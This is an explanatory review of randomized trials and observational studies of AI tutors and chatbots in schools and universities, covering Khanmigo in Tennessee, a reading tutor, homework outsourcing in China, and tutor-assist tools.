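The trial took place in remedial sessions that the schools already ran for pupils in grades 6 to 8 who were below grade level in mathematics. These pupils met daily for 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight, with a teacher or specialist. In each of 18 middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Pupils in those grades spent the session practising on Khan Academy, where they could open Khanmigo with one click. Pupils in the other grades continued their usual remedial work.

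In the comparison grades, 14 of the 18 schools used programs such as Waggle and IXL as part of that usual work, either alone or alongside small-group teaching. The other four used no software. The trial therefore compared Khan Academy with Khanmigo against what the schools were already doing, which is a harder test than a comparison with nothing.

Khan Academy set each pupil's exercises according to their latest scores on MAP, a test the district gives three times a year. The trial also used MAP to measure success. Khanmigo worked by typed chat and did not give answers.

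The average effect of assignment was 0.06 SD per school year. It was 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the second year runs from just above zero to about 0.16 SD, so the gap between the two years could be due to chance. If the gap is real, extra practice is the obvious explanation, since pupils in the chosen grades practised for an average of 5.7 hours in the first year and 10.8 in the second.

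The larger figure, 0.14 SD, estimates the effect on pupils who took part throughout the second year. It is the second-year effect of being assigned to the remedial programme (0.084 SD) divided by the share of the year that assigned pupils spent in it (61%). By the last term, about 40% of the pupils in the analysis had left the programme. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis because dropping them would have removed many of the pupils whom the software had helped most.

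Sal Khan prefers the 0.14 SD estimate, which he describes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* as the gain among pupils who stayed in the programme all year. He argues that it might have been higher if the fastest improvers had stayed too. The researchers deliberately avoided measuring the gain among pupils who stayed, because these were disproportionately pupils whom the software had not helped. Their calculation also assumes that pupils who left kept no benefit. If any of that benefit lasted, the true effect on participants was below 0.14 SD.

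One exploratory result suggests the benefit may shrink as pupils get used to the programme. In the second year, pupils new to the programme gained 0.22 SD more than pupils who had never had it, while pupils in their second year of it gained only 0.09 SD more. Oreopoulos and Low put little weight on this result because it comes from 1,030 pupils who were still struggling enough to be in the sample both years.

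Gains on MAP may also overstate what pupils learned, because the software chose exercises to match MAP's categories. Tennessee's state test has no such link, and Oreopoulos and Low registered it in advance as a second main outcome. They were still waiting for those results in August 2026, and at the end of November their online abstract still included only the MAP results.

### Practice or conversation

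Pupils in the chosen grades got new exercises, a new way of moving through them and an AI tutor at the same time. No group had Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial could not directly measure how much the tutor added. Oreopoulos and Low think practice produced most of the gain.

In Tennessee, where students had access to Khan Academy with an AI tutor, an hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the tutor, by Eames and colleagues, found 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classes that were best at turning practice into mastered skills. The Tennessee figure lies between these two, so practice alone could explain the whole gain.

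This comparison is imprecise. The Tennessee figure could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.015 SD per hour, so the tutor may have added nothing or as much as the practice did. Eames and colleagues also found that weaker students gained less per hour than others, yet the Tennessee pupils, who all entered the programme below grade level, gained more than the average. Oreopoulos and Low attribute this to the supervised sessions.

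Among pupils who had the software, those who mastered one more skill a week scored 0.015 SD higher at the end of term than others with the same starting score. The number of chats with Khanmigo was not associated with scores once the researchers adjusted for skills mastered. That adjustment could hide a real benefit, because it removes any gain that comes from chats helping pupils master skills. Without the adjustment, an extra chat each week went with a score only 0.006 SD higher.

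The message records are more persuasive. For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages to the exercises they were working on, covering about 100,000 exercise attempts. While 96% of the pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil did so on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Between autumn and spring, pupils still in the programme increased their practice from 42 to 48 minutes a week, but their chats stayed at about 2.6 a week.

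Most of the messages pupils sent took little thought. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts, and 13% were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Another 9% had nothing to do with mathematics. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, or about 24 messages per pupil over the year, one for every two days of practice. The bare answers are hard to judge, because a pupil who types "10, 6" when Khanmigo asks for the sides of a rectangle is doing what the tutor's designers wanted.

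So little conversation probably didn't produce most of the gain, though it may have produced some. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that access to Khanmigo did not improve performance beyond Khan Academy practice alone, but the Tennessee trial did not test practice alone. The trial supports only the more limited conclusion that pupils seldom used the tutor and that the gain was no larger than practice could have achieved without it.

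The timetable set daily sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, or at least two hours a week, but the assigned pupils averaged about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy. Assemblies, tests and staff absences took up some of the scheduled time, and the average includes pupils who had left the programme. Those still in it reached 45 minutes a week in the second year.

### A reading tutor, with and without a helper

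Students use some AI tutors for far less than half an hour a week. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied whether children would use an AI reading tutor more if a person sat with them. The trials took place in two American districts, and more than 80% of the participating children came from poor families.

The helper encouraged the children and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. In one district, staff at after-school programmes helped children in grades 1 to 5. In the other, middle school students who were good at English helped children in grades 1 to 3 during the school day. Children were randomly assigned to have a helper or work alone, and all of them had the same software.

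The children were meant to have two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks. The software's provider says children usually begin to benefit at about 30 minutes of use a week. Helpers spent roughly half of each session talking with the children about how things were going, which left about 15 minutes for the software. Children working alone had the full 30 minutes, so the helpers could easily have reduced the time children spent reading.

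| | After-school programmes | During the school day |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the trial | 174 | 181 |
| Working alone: share who ever logged on | 61% | 53% |
| Working alone: minutes a week | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Working alone: stories read a week | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories a week with a helper | 0.20 | 0.92 |

Children with a helper read 71% more stories in one district and 80% more in the other, but from a very low starting point. Over the whole study, the extra time on the software was about 22 minutes per child after school and 98 minutes during the school day. Reading scores did not improve. Helpers had no clear effect on whether a child ever logged on, so the extra use came mostly from children who were already using the software.

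These trials cannot show whether the software teaches reading, because both groups had it and hardly anyone used it much. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). The researchers also don't know why use was so low. The children may have found the software dull, or their teachers may have given them something else to do, which could have been just as useful.

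Among the children working alone, those who logged on were more likely to already be high achievers and less likely to receive special education. If a school buys an AI tutor for its weakest readers, its stronger readers may therefore use it most.

### The 5 percent problem

Schools had trouble getting students to use practice software long before AI tutors. As a rule of thumb, only about 5% of students use such programs as much as recommended, which Laurence Holt called the "5 percent problem" in a 2024 article in Education Next. Studies of these programs often report gains only for the students who did use them as recommended. The Isegoria blog post *Education technology is widely used, but growth in achievement has not followed* (2026) gives three examples: 0.26 SD for Khan Academy in a study covering 99 districts, 0.20 SD for DreamBox and 0.22 SD for i-Ready.

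If a program raises scores by 0.26 SD for the 5% of students who use it as directed and does nothing for the rest, the average gain across all students with a licence is 0.05 × 0.26, or 0.013 SD, which is too small for a district to notice. Even the 0.26 SD is probably too high, because students who use a program as directed are likely to be those who would have improved anyway.

A study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, looks like an exception. Schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, made it available to 6,000 middle school pupils in 2025–26 (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Teachers assigned the problems, and pupils could ask for help by typing, drawing on a virtual whiteboard or talking to a cartoon version of their teacher. Half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end mathematics test than similar pupils who used Goblins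 less or not at all.

The study did not assign pupils to Goblins at random, so it cannot show that Goblins caused the difference. Pupils who completed more problems may have been more diligent or absent less often. Some teachers set Goblins problems for the whole class while others skipped it, and a teacher who sets practice every week may be better organized in other ways. The study could also understate any benefit, because the district encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling pupils. The researchers compared pupils who looked similar in their data, but school records contain little information about diligence.

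The size of the difference is another reason to doubt that it is an effect of using Goblins, which is how the company's website presents it. The company says two problems take about five minutes. At that pace, the 50 problems that qualified a pupil for the high-use group take about two hours, and a gain of 0.11 SD in two hours would be around seven times the hourly gain from Khan Academy in Tennessee. Many pupils did more than 50 problems, but even if the group averaged six hours, the gain per hour would be two and a half times as large as in Tennessee.

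Goblins also reached half the pupils partly because the target was low. Only 6% used it for the more usually recommended half an hour a week, almost exactly what the 5 percent rule predicts. But it does seem new for so many pupils to use such software a little. Jing Liu, the University of Maryland researcher behind the study (and a separate trial in which an AI assistant lowered university students' grades), thinks the spoken conversation helped, especially among English learners and pupils with disabilities. Barshay points out that teachers' control over the problems may have helped too. An older program, ASSISTments, also got good results from small amounts of practice set by teachers.

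Accelerate, the American research organization that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomized trial. It had independent researchers evaluate several AI tools in 2025–26, including Goblins. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), Accelerate promises to summarize every study, including the disappointing ones, which should make it easier to tell whether Goblins is unusual.

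### Khan Academy changes course

In 2023 Sal Khan predicted that AI would bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". By April 2026 he had changed his mind about the first version of Khanmigo. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said in Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared it to a tutor who waits at the back of a classroom for students to come over, though most never will.

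Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said that students were not good at asking questions and that the AI could respond only to what they asked. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana who tried Khanmigo early on, said that students who had not engaged with the material did not know what to ask. She said her students were also frustrated that it sometimes made mistakes and would not give them the answer. She has stopped using it in class.

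Khan Academy's own *Learning in the Open* also reports low use, with only around 15% of students who have access to Khanmigo engaging with it. A far higher share of the Tennessee pupils had tried it, but they had a supervised session every day and were counted if they sent a single message in the year.

In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan blames the design of Khanmigo's first version rather than AI tutoring itself. That version sat beside the exercises and left students to notice that they needed help. The new version starts up during practice without waiting for a question. It prompts students to explain how they reached an answer and offers to review earlier skills they have not mastered. Khan Academy tried the new version in some districts and planned to give it to all its partner districts in summer 2026, after the Tennessee trial had ended.

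The first school year with the new version is still under way, so nobody yet knows whether it raises test scores. Khan Academy has so far published results from about 20 short product tests between October 2025 and April 2026, comparing versions of Khanmigo on live users. When the model received a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers, students did 3.4% better on the next problem, which they solved without help. Offering to review earlier skills that students were missing improved that result by 2.7%. A measure of how actively students were thinking rose by about 5% when the model received the past day's chats on the same skill.

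Khan Academy ran these tests on more than 15 million chats, so even small differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the tests measure whether students get the next problem right, and a student who does may have forgotten the method by the following week. The tests also cover only students who were already talking to Khanmigo. The typical pupil in Tennessee never opened a chat in 83% of the exercises in which they made a mistake, and better chats would not help with those exercises.

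### Weak motivation or a poor interface

One explanation for low use is that most students do not want this kind of help. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat in August 2026 that AI can already be a good tutor for a motivated student, but that most students don't use it that way. Asking for help takes effort now for a benefit later, and a student can always guess again instead. Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive* refers to its writer's 2023 prediction that AI could transform learning for motivated children and would be "mere meh" for the rest.

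The other explanation is that the tools were badly designed for children. The version of Khanmigo that pupils used in Tennessee was a text box, and it generally waited for them to type first. A tutor that could talk, remember the pupil and offer help after a mistake might get far more use, even from pupils who would never ask for help.

Khan Academy inadvertently tested part of this idea during the Tennessee trial. On 29 January 2026 it changed Khanmigo so that the chat window opened automatically soon after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it, whether or not they had made a mistake. Having to click to open the window was evidently not what had been stopping them. But pupils still had to start most conversations themselves, so this is weak evidence about a tutor that takes the initiative.

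A second experiment in the same district is more informative on that point. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built practice software called NUMI, which more than 6,000 middle school pupils used for one class period in March 2026. Some pupils, chosen at random, had an AI tutor that appeared without being asked and walked them through their mistakes. Some pupils, also chosen at random, had to give three correct answers in a row before they could move on.

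Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and finished about one fewer question in the first exercise. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right, and the improvement was larger when a rule also required them to get three questions right in a row. The rule gives pupils a reason to listen, because a pupil who gets an answer out of the tutor still has to solve the next problem alone. A week later, pupils with both the tutor and the rule were about three percentage points more likely to answer a question on the first practised skill correctly than pupils with the rule alone, though the difference is only marginally significant.

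So pupils will work with an AI tutor when it starts the conversation and they cannot easily skip ahead, at least for one lesson with a teacher in the room. We can't tell from the trial whether they would still do so in the thirtieth lesson. The rule shaped their behaviour as much as the tutor did, so the result only partly supports the case for better interfaces.

The evidence for voice is weaker still. Liu's view that talking drew pupils to Goblins is a guess, because no one has compared Goblins with and without speech. Amira, a reading tutor with an animated character, listens to children read aloud, and LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes one New Mexico family's experience with it. When the daughter stumbled over the word "usually", Amira had her work on its definition, which she already knew. The son looked at the screen and refused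 to start. A better model might have understood the daughter's mistake, but the son refused before he had read anything aloud. Amira's chief executive says many independent studies have found benefits from the program.

Neither explanation accounts for the differences between places that used the same software. In one school in the study by Robinson and colleagues, children working alone averaged 18 minutes a week on the reading tutor, more than three times the average for children working alone in the district with the heavier use. In Tennessee, hours of practice nearly doubled from one year to the next with little change in the product. The school's high average is more likely to be the result of adults setting aside time for the tutor and expecting children to use it than of the children being three times as motivated.

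The largest differences in use so far seem to have come from timetables, teachers' assignments and rules about when students can move on. Better design will probably raise use too, and the new Khanmigo is a reasonable attempt. Because use depends so much on supervision, the cost of an AI tutor includes the adult who provides it. Hamilton County was already paying its remedial teachers, so it only had to add the software licence. A district without remedial sessions would have to pay for supervision as well.

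## What happens when AI does the student's work

Many students ignore the AI tutor their school has bought but use a general-purpose chatbot for homework on their own initiative. A chatbot usually answers the question it gets, so students can hand in better homework with less effort. They may also learn less, depending on what the homework was for.

Teachers set equations as homework so that pupils practise the method. A pupil who solves ten equations has to recall the method ten times, notice when it goes wrong and work out why. Copying the answers from a chatbot produces much the same page without any of that practice. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) call this homework outsourcing in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*.

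Psychologists have good evidence that the effort matters. Strömberg and colleagues cite a review by Dunlosky and colleagues, which put practice testing among the most effective ways to study, well ahead of spending the same time on other kinds of study. Homework questions are a form of practice testing. Learning and the Brain's *AI and Learning* describes a study in which students prepared a presentation with or without AI. Those with AI spent 3.2 hours on it, while those without AI spent 5.8 hours and learned more.

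Students learn nothing from some kinds of effort, though. A student who would otherwise spend twenty minutes hunting for a definition loses little by asking a chatbot for it, and might spend the time saved on harder problems. So AI could raise or lower learning, and the only way to find out which is to test students without it.

### A Turkish high school

The clearest experiment on this took place in Türkiye, and Bastani and colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a methods exercise that simulates the trial, nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 in 50 classrooms at one large high school took part. The school had already placed students in classrooms at random, so the researchers randomized whole classrooms.

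The students practised mathematics problems and then took a closed-book test in the same 90-minute session. One group practised without AI. Another had an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, which gave answers when students asked for them. The remaining students had a version of GPT-4 that gave hints and held back the answers. Ramirez (2026), in *GPT-4 Made Students 127% Better at Homework and 17% Worse at Math*, gives the results, which compare each AI group with the group that had no AI:

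| | Practice problems, with AI | Test, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The title of Ramirez's article combines a 127% gain in practice with a 17% loss on the test, but these results come from different groups. The students who gained 127% had hints, and they did no worse on the test.

Copying is the likely reason for the 17% fall. Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) reported that students probably pasted in answers and so engaged less with the material. Strömberg and colleagues note that, despite the fall, students who had used AI did not think they had learned less.

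Restrictions such as holding back answers are often called guardrails, and the Turkish trial is the main evidence that they work. The guardrails prevented the harm, but students with the hints did no better than students without AI on the test, which they took alone, even though they had scored more than twice as high in practice.

Students took the test straight after the practice, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when a student uses a chatbot for every assignment for a year. The researchers also decided which tool each class would use, whereas students at home decide for themselves.

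### Two and a half years in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues studied students who chose for themselves whether to use generative AI. Their data cover 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in a county in central China, from September 2022 to June 2025. The county has more than a million people and an annual output per person of just under $6,000. The share of students who had used generative AI rose from almost zero to about 80% over the period, and the most popular tools included Doubao and DeepSeek.

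In June 2025 the local education bureau surveyed the students and asked when they had first used AI. The bureau also supplied their marks on weekly homework and monthly closed-book exams. Students collected and submitted their homework through an online platform, which recorded how long each assignment took.

The researchers compared how users' and non-users' marks changed over time, because the two groups might have differed from the start. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose students who start using AI in January average 102 in the December exam and 85 in July, while students who never use it go from 100 to 103. The users have dropped 17 points and the others have gained 3, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 20 points. Comparing changes removes the effect of the 2-point gap at the start and of anything that changes everyone's marks equally, such as an easier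 exam. The researchers did this for each starting month and averaged the results.

The method gives the right answer only if, without AI, the users' marks would have moved in parallel with the other students'. Researchers can't observe this, so they can only check whether the two groups' marks moved in parallel before the users took up AI, and in this county they did.

After about six months of AI use, the Chinese students' homework marks were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their monthly exam marks were 20% lower. In Türkiye the harm was immediate, perhaps because the researchers had already loaded the practice questions into the chatbot, while the Chinese students had to work out for themselves how to do their homework with general-purpose tools.

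Losses in the entrance exams took longer to appear. Students who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24% lower in the exam for senior high school and 18% lower in the exam for college. Across all users, including recent ones, the average loss was 7%. The entrance exams cover several years of work, and a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI.

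Homework times suggest that most long-term AI users were having AI do the work. Even the fastest students without AI generally needed about 50 minutes per assignment, so Strömberg and colleagues counted AI users who took less as outsourcing. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than that, and they had very high homework marks and very low exam marks. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent as long, and they had not been better students to begin with.

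Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, takes this as a sign that around one in five used AI to help with their work rather than replace it. Riley (2026), in *the 50 percent problem*, replies that these students got no visible benefit from AI either. The data fit both statements, since the careful users did about as well in exams as non-users. But the data do not show that making the other users spend longer would restore their marks because, as Strömberg and colleagues point out, careful users may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI.

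The claim behind Riley's title, that half of all students had handed their homework over to AI completely, overstates the finding. The 50% refers to students who had used AI for more than five months and finished in under 45 minutes. About a fifth of students had never used AI, so the share of all students was at most 40%.

Heavier AI use was associated with larger losses. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5% in monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. Students in the lower grades lost more than those in the higher grades (24% against 17%), and the strongest third of students lost more than the weakest third (24% against 16%). Losses averaged 27% in social science subjects, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Most trials of AI cover mathematics, programming or foreign languages, so they may not cover the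 subjects with the largest losses.

### Whether the loss can be so large

Strömberg and colleagues estimate that monthly exam marks fell by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the 8th percentile. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls this drop extraordinarily large by the standards of education research.

The choice of SD explains part of this. The researchers averaged each student's marks across seven to nine subjects. These averages vary less from student to student than marks in one subject do, because a student who is weak in one subject is often stronger in another. In mathematics alone, a 22% loss was 0.84 SD, so one SD was about 26% of the average mark. For the average across subjects, a 20% loss was 1.4 SD, so one SD was only about 14%. Most other studies test a single subject, so 0.84 SD is the fairer figure to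 compare with their results.

The effect is still very large. It would move an average student down to the 20th percentile, and it is more than three times the 0.25 SD that Riley cites for American pupils' losses in mathematics after the pandemic. Yet the Chinese students cut their homework by only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that students who outsourced their main homework probably outsourced smaller tasks too, that students learn more from an hour of practice than from an hour of ordinary study, and that those who skip practice get less out of the next lesson. These explanations are plausible, but the study does not test them.

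They also argue that their result resembles the 17% fall in Türkiye, but the comparison is weak because a percentage of the average mark depends on how hard the test is. For example, a 17% fall is about 5 points on a test with an average of 30, while a 20% fall is 16 points on a test with an average of 80.

The comparison group is another reason for caution, because students who had never used AI by June 2025 were unusual and might have had stricter parents or no phone. But users and non-users had similar family backgrounds, and their average exam marks were within about 0.2% of each other before the users started using AI. The estimates barely changed when the researchers expanded the comparison group to include students who had not yet started using AI.

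Even if the two groups of students were alike beforehand, another change could have pushed some towards AI and hurt their marks at the same time. Demombynes suggests parents leaving to work elsewhere as one example. This happens to many Chinese children, their marks suffer, and some of them may turn to AI for help. A first smartphone could have a similar effect, since it comes with games and videos as well as chatbots. Strömberg and colleagues reply that marks almost never fell this far without AI. They found only five cases in which the average of a student not using AI fell by more than 20% over six months. Demombynes accepts that other shocks cannot fully explain the fall and thinks they probably played a very minor part.

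The reply is good, although five is surprisingly low. Averages over several subjects and months are steady, but in a group this large one would expect illness and family trouble to cause more big falls. Seeing the same pattern in data from another county would be reassuring.

Students reported the starting dates from memory. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each app, but nobody knows how many did. Marks did not start to fall before the reported dates, as they would have if those dates were too late. Dates that were too early would make the decline look slower but no smaller. Students who used AI but denied it would have been in the comparison group, which would make the loss look smaller than it was.

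Henkel adds that the paper gives little insight into the quality of the exams. Classroom teachers write and mark the monthly ones, but users' marks fell by a similar 23% in exams that used the same questions across the county. Outside experts set and mark the entrance exams, but students sit each one only once, so the researchers had no earlier results from the same exam to compare, which weakens that evidence. The two-year losses also depend on the small number of students who were using AI by mid-2023.

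The evidence that outsourcing homework to AI lowered exam marks in this county is strong, though the size of the loss is much less certain. Homework marks rose, homework time fell and exam marks dropped, all starting when students said they had begun to use AI. Exam marks dropped most among the heaviest users.

This loss was easy to miss at the time. Few students used AI at first, so the researchers estimate that it lowered the county's average by only 3.4% in the two school years to June 2024. The figure reached 9.9% by June 2025. Each teacher saw only one subject, where students without AI also had falls this large about 4% of the time. Homework marks didn't reveal the loss either, because among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest marks tended to do worst in exams.

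The harm may be shrinking. Students who had used AI for five months lost about 25% in early 2023 and about 16% in June 2025, perhaps because students and teachers had adapted. Riley doubts this will last, since companies now market AI agents to students, and an agent can complete a whole task with less student involvement than a chatbot needs.

### A university adds an assistant to its courses

The University of Maryland built its own AI assistant and planned to offer it to all 40,000 students. Barshay reports that the provost, Jennifer King Rice, first asked Jing Liu to study it. The trial, in autumn 2025, covered 30 instructors and 2,379 students. Liu's team randomly assigned 15 instructors to add the assistant to their courses and the other 15 to teach without it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and searched course materials that the instructor had selected.

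Grades fell by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course, according to the team's October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. The abstract of a later version by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, also gives an estimate for all the courses, a loss of 0.29 SD. That estimate misses the usual standard of statistical significance. If the assistant had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between 5% and 10% of the time. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between subjects, but it leaves fewer instructors to compare.

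In the same-course comparison, participation on the course website (discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments) fell by 0.90 SD. Page views fell by 0.37 SD and active days by 0.51 SD. Some of this could be harmless, because a student who asks the assistant about a deadline doesn't need to open the course page, but skipped quizzes are more worrying. Final grades fell more than twice as much for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

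Outsourcing does not explain these results well. In Türkiye and China, AI raised marks on the work students did with it, but in Maryland, homework marks stayed the same or fell.

The reported loss of 0.37 SD is hard to attribute to the assistant because few students used it. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so for a single session. Most courses had almost no use. If the whole loss came from that 15%, each of them would have lost about 2.5 SD, which is not credible. Bartanen concludes that many of the original paper's main claims are unsupported at best.

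The harm would therefore have to reach students who never opened the assistant. L O L G O P (2026), in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a pseudonymous blog post, reports that grades fell among these students too. The post suggests that the assistant's presence changed how students worked by making AI seem expected or permissible. They might, for example, have used ChatGPT more. Students can react to AI that they do not use themselves. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a trial in which pupils felt less motivated when their teachers used AI.

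Chance differences between instructors are a simpler explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 30 instructors, rather than the 2,379 students, to groups. Stricter instructors give lower final grades, and students have less recorded participation when their instructor sets fewer quizzes and online discussions. If a few strict instructors who set little online work were assigned to the AI group, the results would look much like these. Significance tests are meant to account for such chance differences, but they are less reliable with so few instructors.

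Bartanen also objects to calling this a trial of tutoring. The assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a mode that guided students towards them, and only two instructors ended the term in that mode. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11.3% involved practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Liu and colleagues say their findings concern the assistant as the university set it up and do not establish what a more guided tutor would do.

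A smaller experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had different results. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, Rojas describes a semester in which one section of a course could use AI and the other could not. The two sections did about equally well on their exams, and the section with AI participated more actively in class. According to UMass Amherst, students took the exams on paper without AI, the sample was small, and many of the outcomes were self-reported. With only two sections, the experiment is weak evidence that AI is harmless, but it is a reason not to assume that AI in a course makes students participate less.

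### Guardrails, and the chatbot in another window

The evidence that giving students answers harms learning comes mostly from Türkiye, where researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot. Evidence from China on what students do when left to themselves supports it. The main evidence that an AI assistant can displace other course activity comes from Maryland, and it is too weak to support a firm conclusion.

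Guardrails address the problem of AI supplying answers. Besides the Turkish trial, the evidence includes the one-lesson experiment in Tennessee by Oreopoulos and colleagues, in which adding an AI tutor to the three-in-a-row rule produced a small, marginally significant gain a week later. Oreopoulos told FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, that he did not want to call this a game changer, only a hint of some positive value.

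Restricting students' use of AI can also reduce how much they learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam from a textbook. Some had no AI, some had an AI tutor throughout, and some could use the tutor only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students with unrestricted access scored significantly higher than those who had to read first.

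The results may differ from those in Türkiye because the students had different incentives. Fischer and colleagues rewarded exam performance, so copying an answer while studying would have earned students nothing. With homework, students often earn credit for the answer itself. A student who wants to learn will probably do well with an open chatbot, as the Harvard physics students did with their tutor, and guardrails matter most for students who mainly want to finish the work.

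Those are also the students most likely to use a different tool. In the Turkish classrooms, the researchers supplied the tool, but guardrails apply only to work done inside the tool that has them. A pupil at home who gets a hint from the school's tutor can paste the same question into a chatbot and have the answer in seconds. Strömberg and colleagues note that AI tutoring tools were already available in China at little or no cost, and most students did not choose them. American students have the same options. FutureEd reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that many college students appear to use AI to get answers and avoid mental work.

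Strömberg and colleagues suggest three responses: telling students what they lose by outsourcing their homework, giving more weight to closed-book exams, and having parents and teachers monitor time spent on homework instead of marks. None has been through a trial in their county. Students can easily defeat time monitoring by leaving an assignment open for an hour. Giving exams more weight may not help, because a single closed-book exam already decides who gets into college in China, and most AI users outsourced their homework anyway. They may not have connected outsourcing with their falling marks, because the marks slipped over months while their homework looked better than ever. If so, telling them about the link is worth trying first, because it costs almost nothing.

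A more reliable remedy is for students to practise at school, where an adult can see their screens. If a school pays someone $40 an hour to supervise 25 students for two and a half hours a week, about as much homework time as the Chinese users gave up, the supervision costs $4 per student per week, or $144 over a 36-week school year. That is almost ten times what the Khan Academy programme in Tennessee cost.

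## AI that supports a human tutor

If pupils need an adult with them to get much out of an AI tutor, AI might do more good by helping that adult. It could improve what a human tutor says, or let each tutor look after more pupils, which would save more money.

### Alternating a tutor with software

Before language models existed, schools could already use software to let each tutor teach more students. *Can Technology Facilitate Scale?* (Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of this approach with more than 4,000 students at seven high schools in Chicago and New York, from 2018 to 2020. Saga Education, a non-profit, put four ninth graders at a table with one tutor for a 50-minute period every school day. Two worked with the tutor while the other two practised on ALEKS, a computer-assisted learning program, and they swapped the next day. Each tutor taught six periods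 a day, so had about 24 students. In Saga's earlier programme, pairs of students saw a tutor every day, so a tutor with the same timetable would have had 12.

In 2018–19, assignment raised standardized mathematics test scores by 0.19 SD, and participation raised them by 0.23 SD. Participants failed 22% fewer mathematics courses than they otherwise would have, and their mathematics grades were still better halfway through the following year. The pandemic closed the schools before the second year's tests, but mid-year grades had risen by about as much as in the first year.

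These gains are nearly as large as those from Saga's daily tutoring. The alternating version needed half as many tutors and cost about 30% less, at roughly $2,600 per student per year, according to Social Programs That Work (2024).

No trial randomly assigned students to either daily tutoring or the version that alternates a tutor with ALEKS, so the comparison between them relies on separate trials. The trial of the alternating version also had no group that saw a tutor every other day and did something else in between, so ALEKS may have added a lot or almost nothing. A school can buy the combined program without knowing how much ALEKS contributes, but anyone who hopes to improve the program by replacing ALEKS with an AI tutor would need to know.

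Saga scheduled students for about two hours a week on ALEKS, with a tutor at the table. That is far more time than pupils spent on Khan Academy in Tennessee or on the AI reading tutor, even when they had a helper.

### Suggesting replies to a tutor

A language model can also help with the tutoring itself. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) built a tool for people who tutor by typed chat. A tutor who isn't sure how to respond to a pupil's wrong answer, for example, can click a button, and the software removes the names from the recent messages and sends them to a language model. The model also gets instructions that the researchers developed by asking experienced teachers to think aloud about pupils' mistakes.

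The tutor then sees three possible replies and can send or edit one, ask for new ones, or choose a different teaching strategy from a list. A hurried tutor might have typed "Please recheck your answer," when a better reply would ask how the pupil got that answer. The pupil never sees the tool, and the tutor can ignore it.

The trial ran for seven weeks in spring 2024 in a school district in the southern United States, with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6. The researchers randomly chose which tutors got the tool. At the end of each lesson pupils could take a short quiz, called an exit ticket, which they had to pass before moving on. They passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with tutors who did not.

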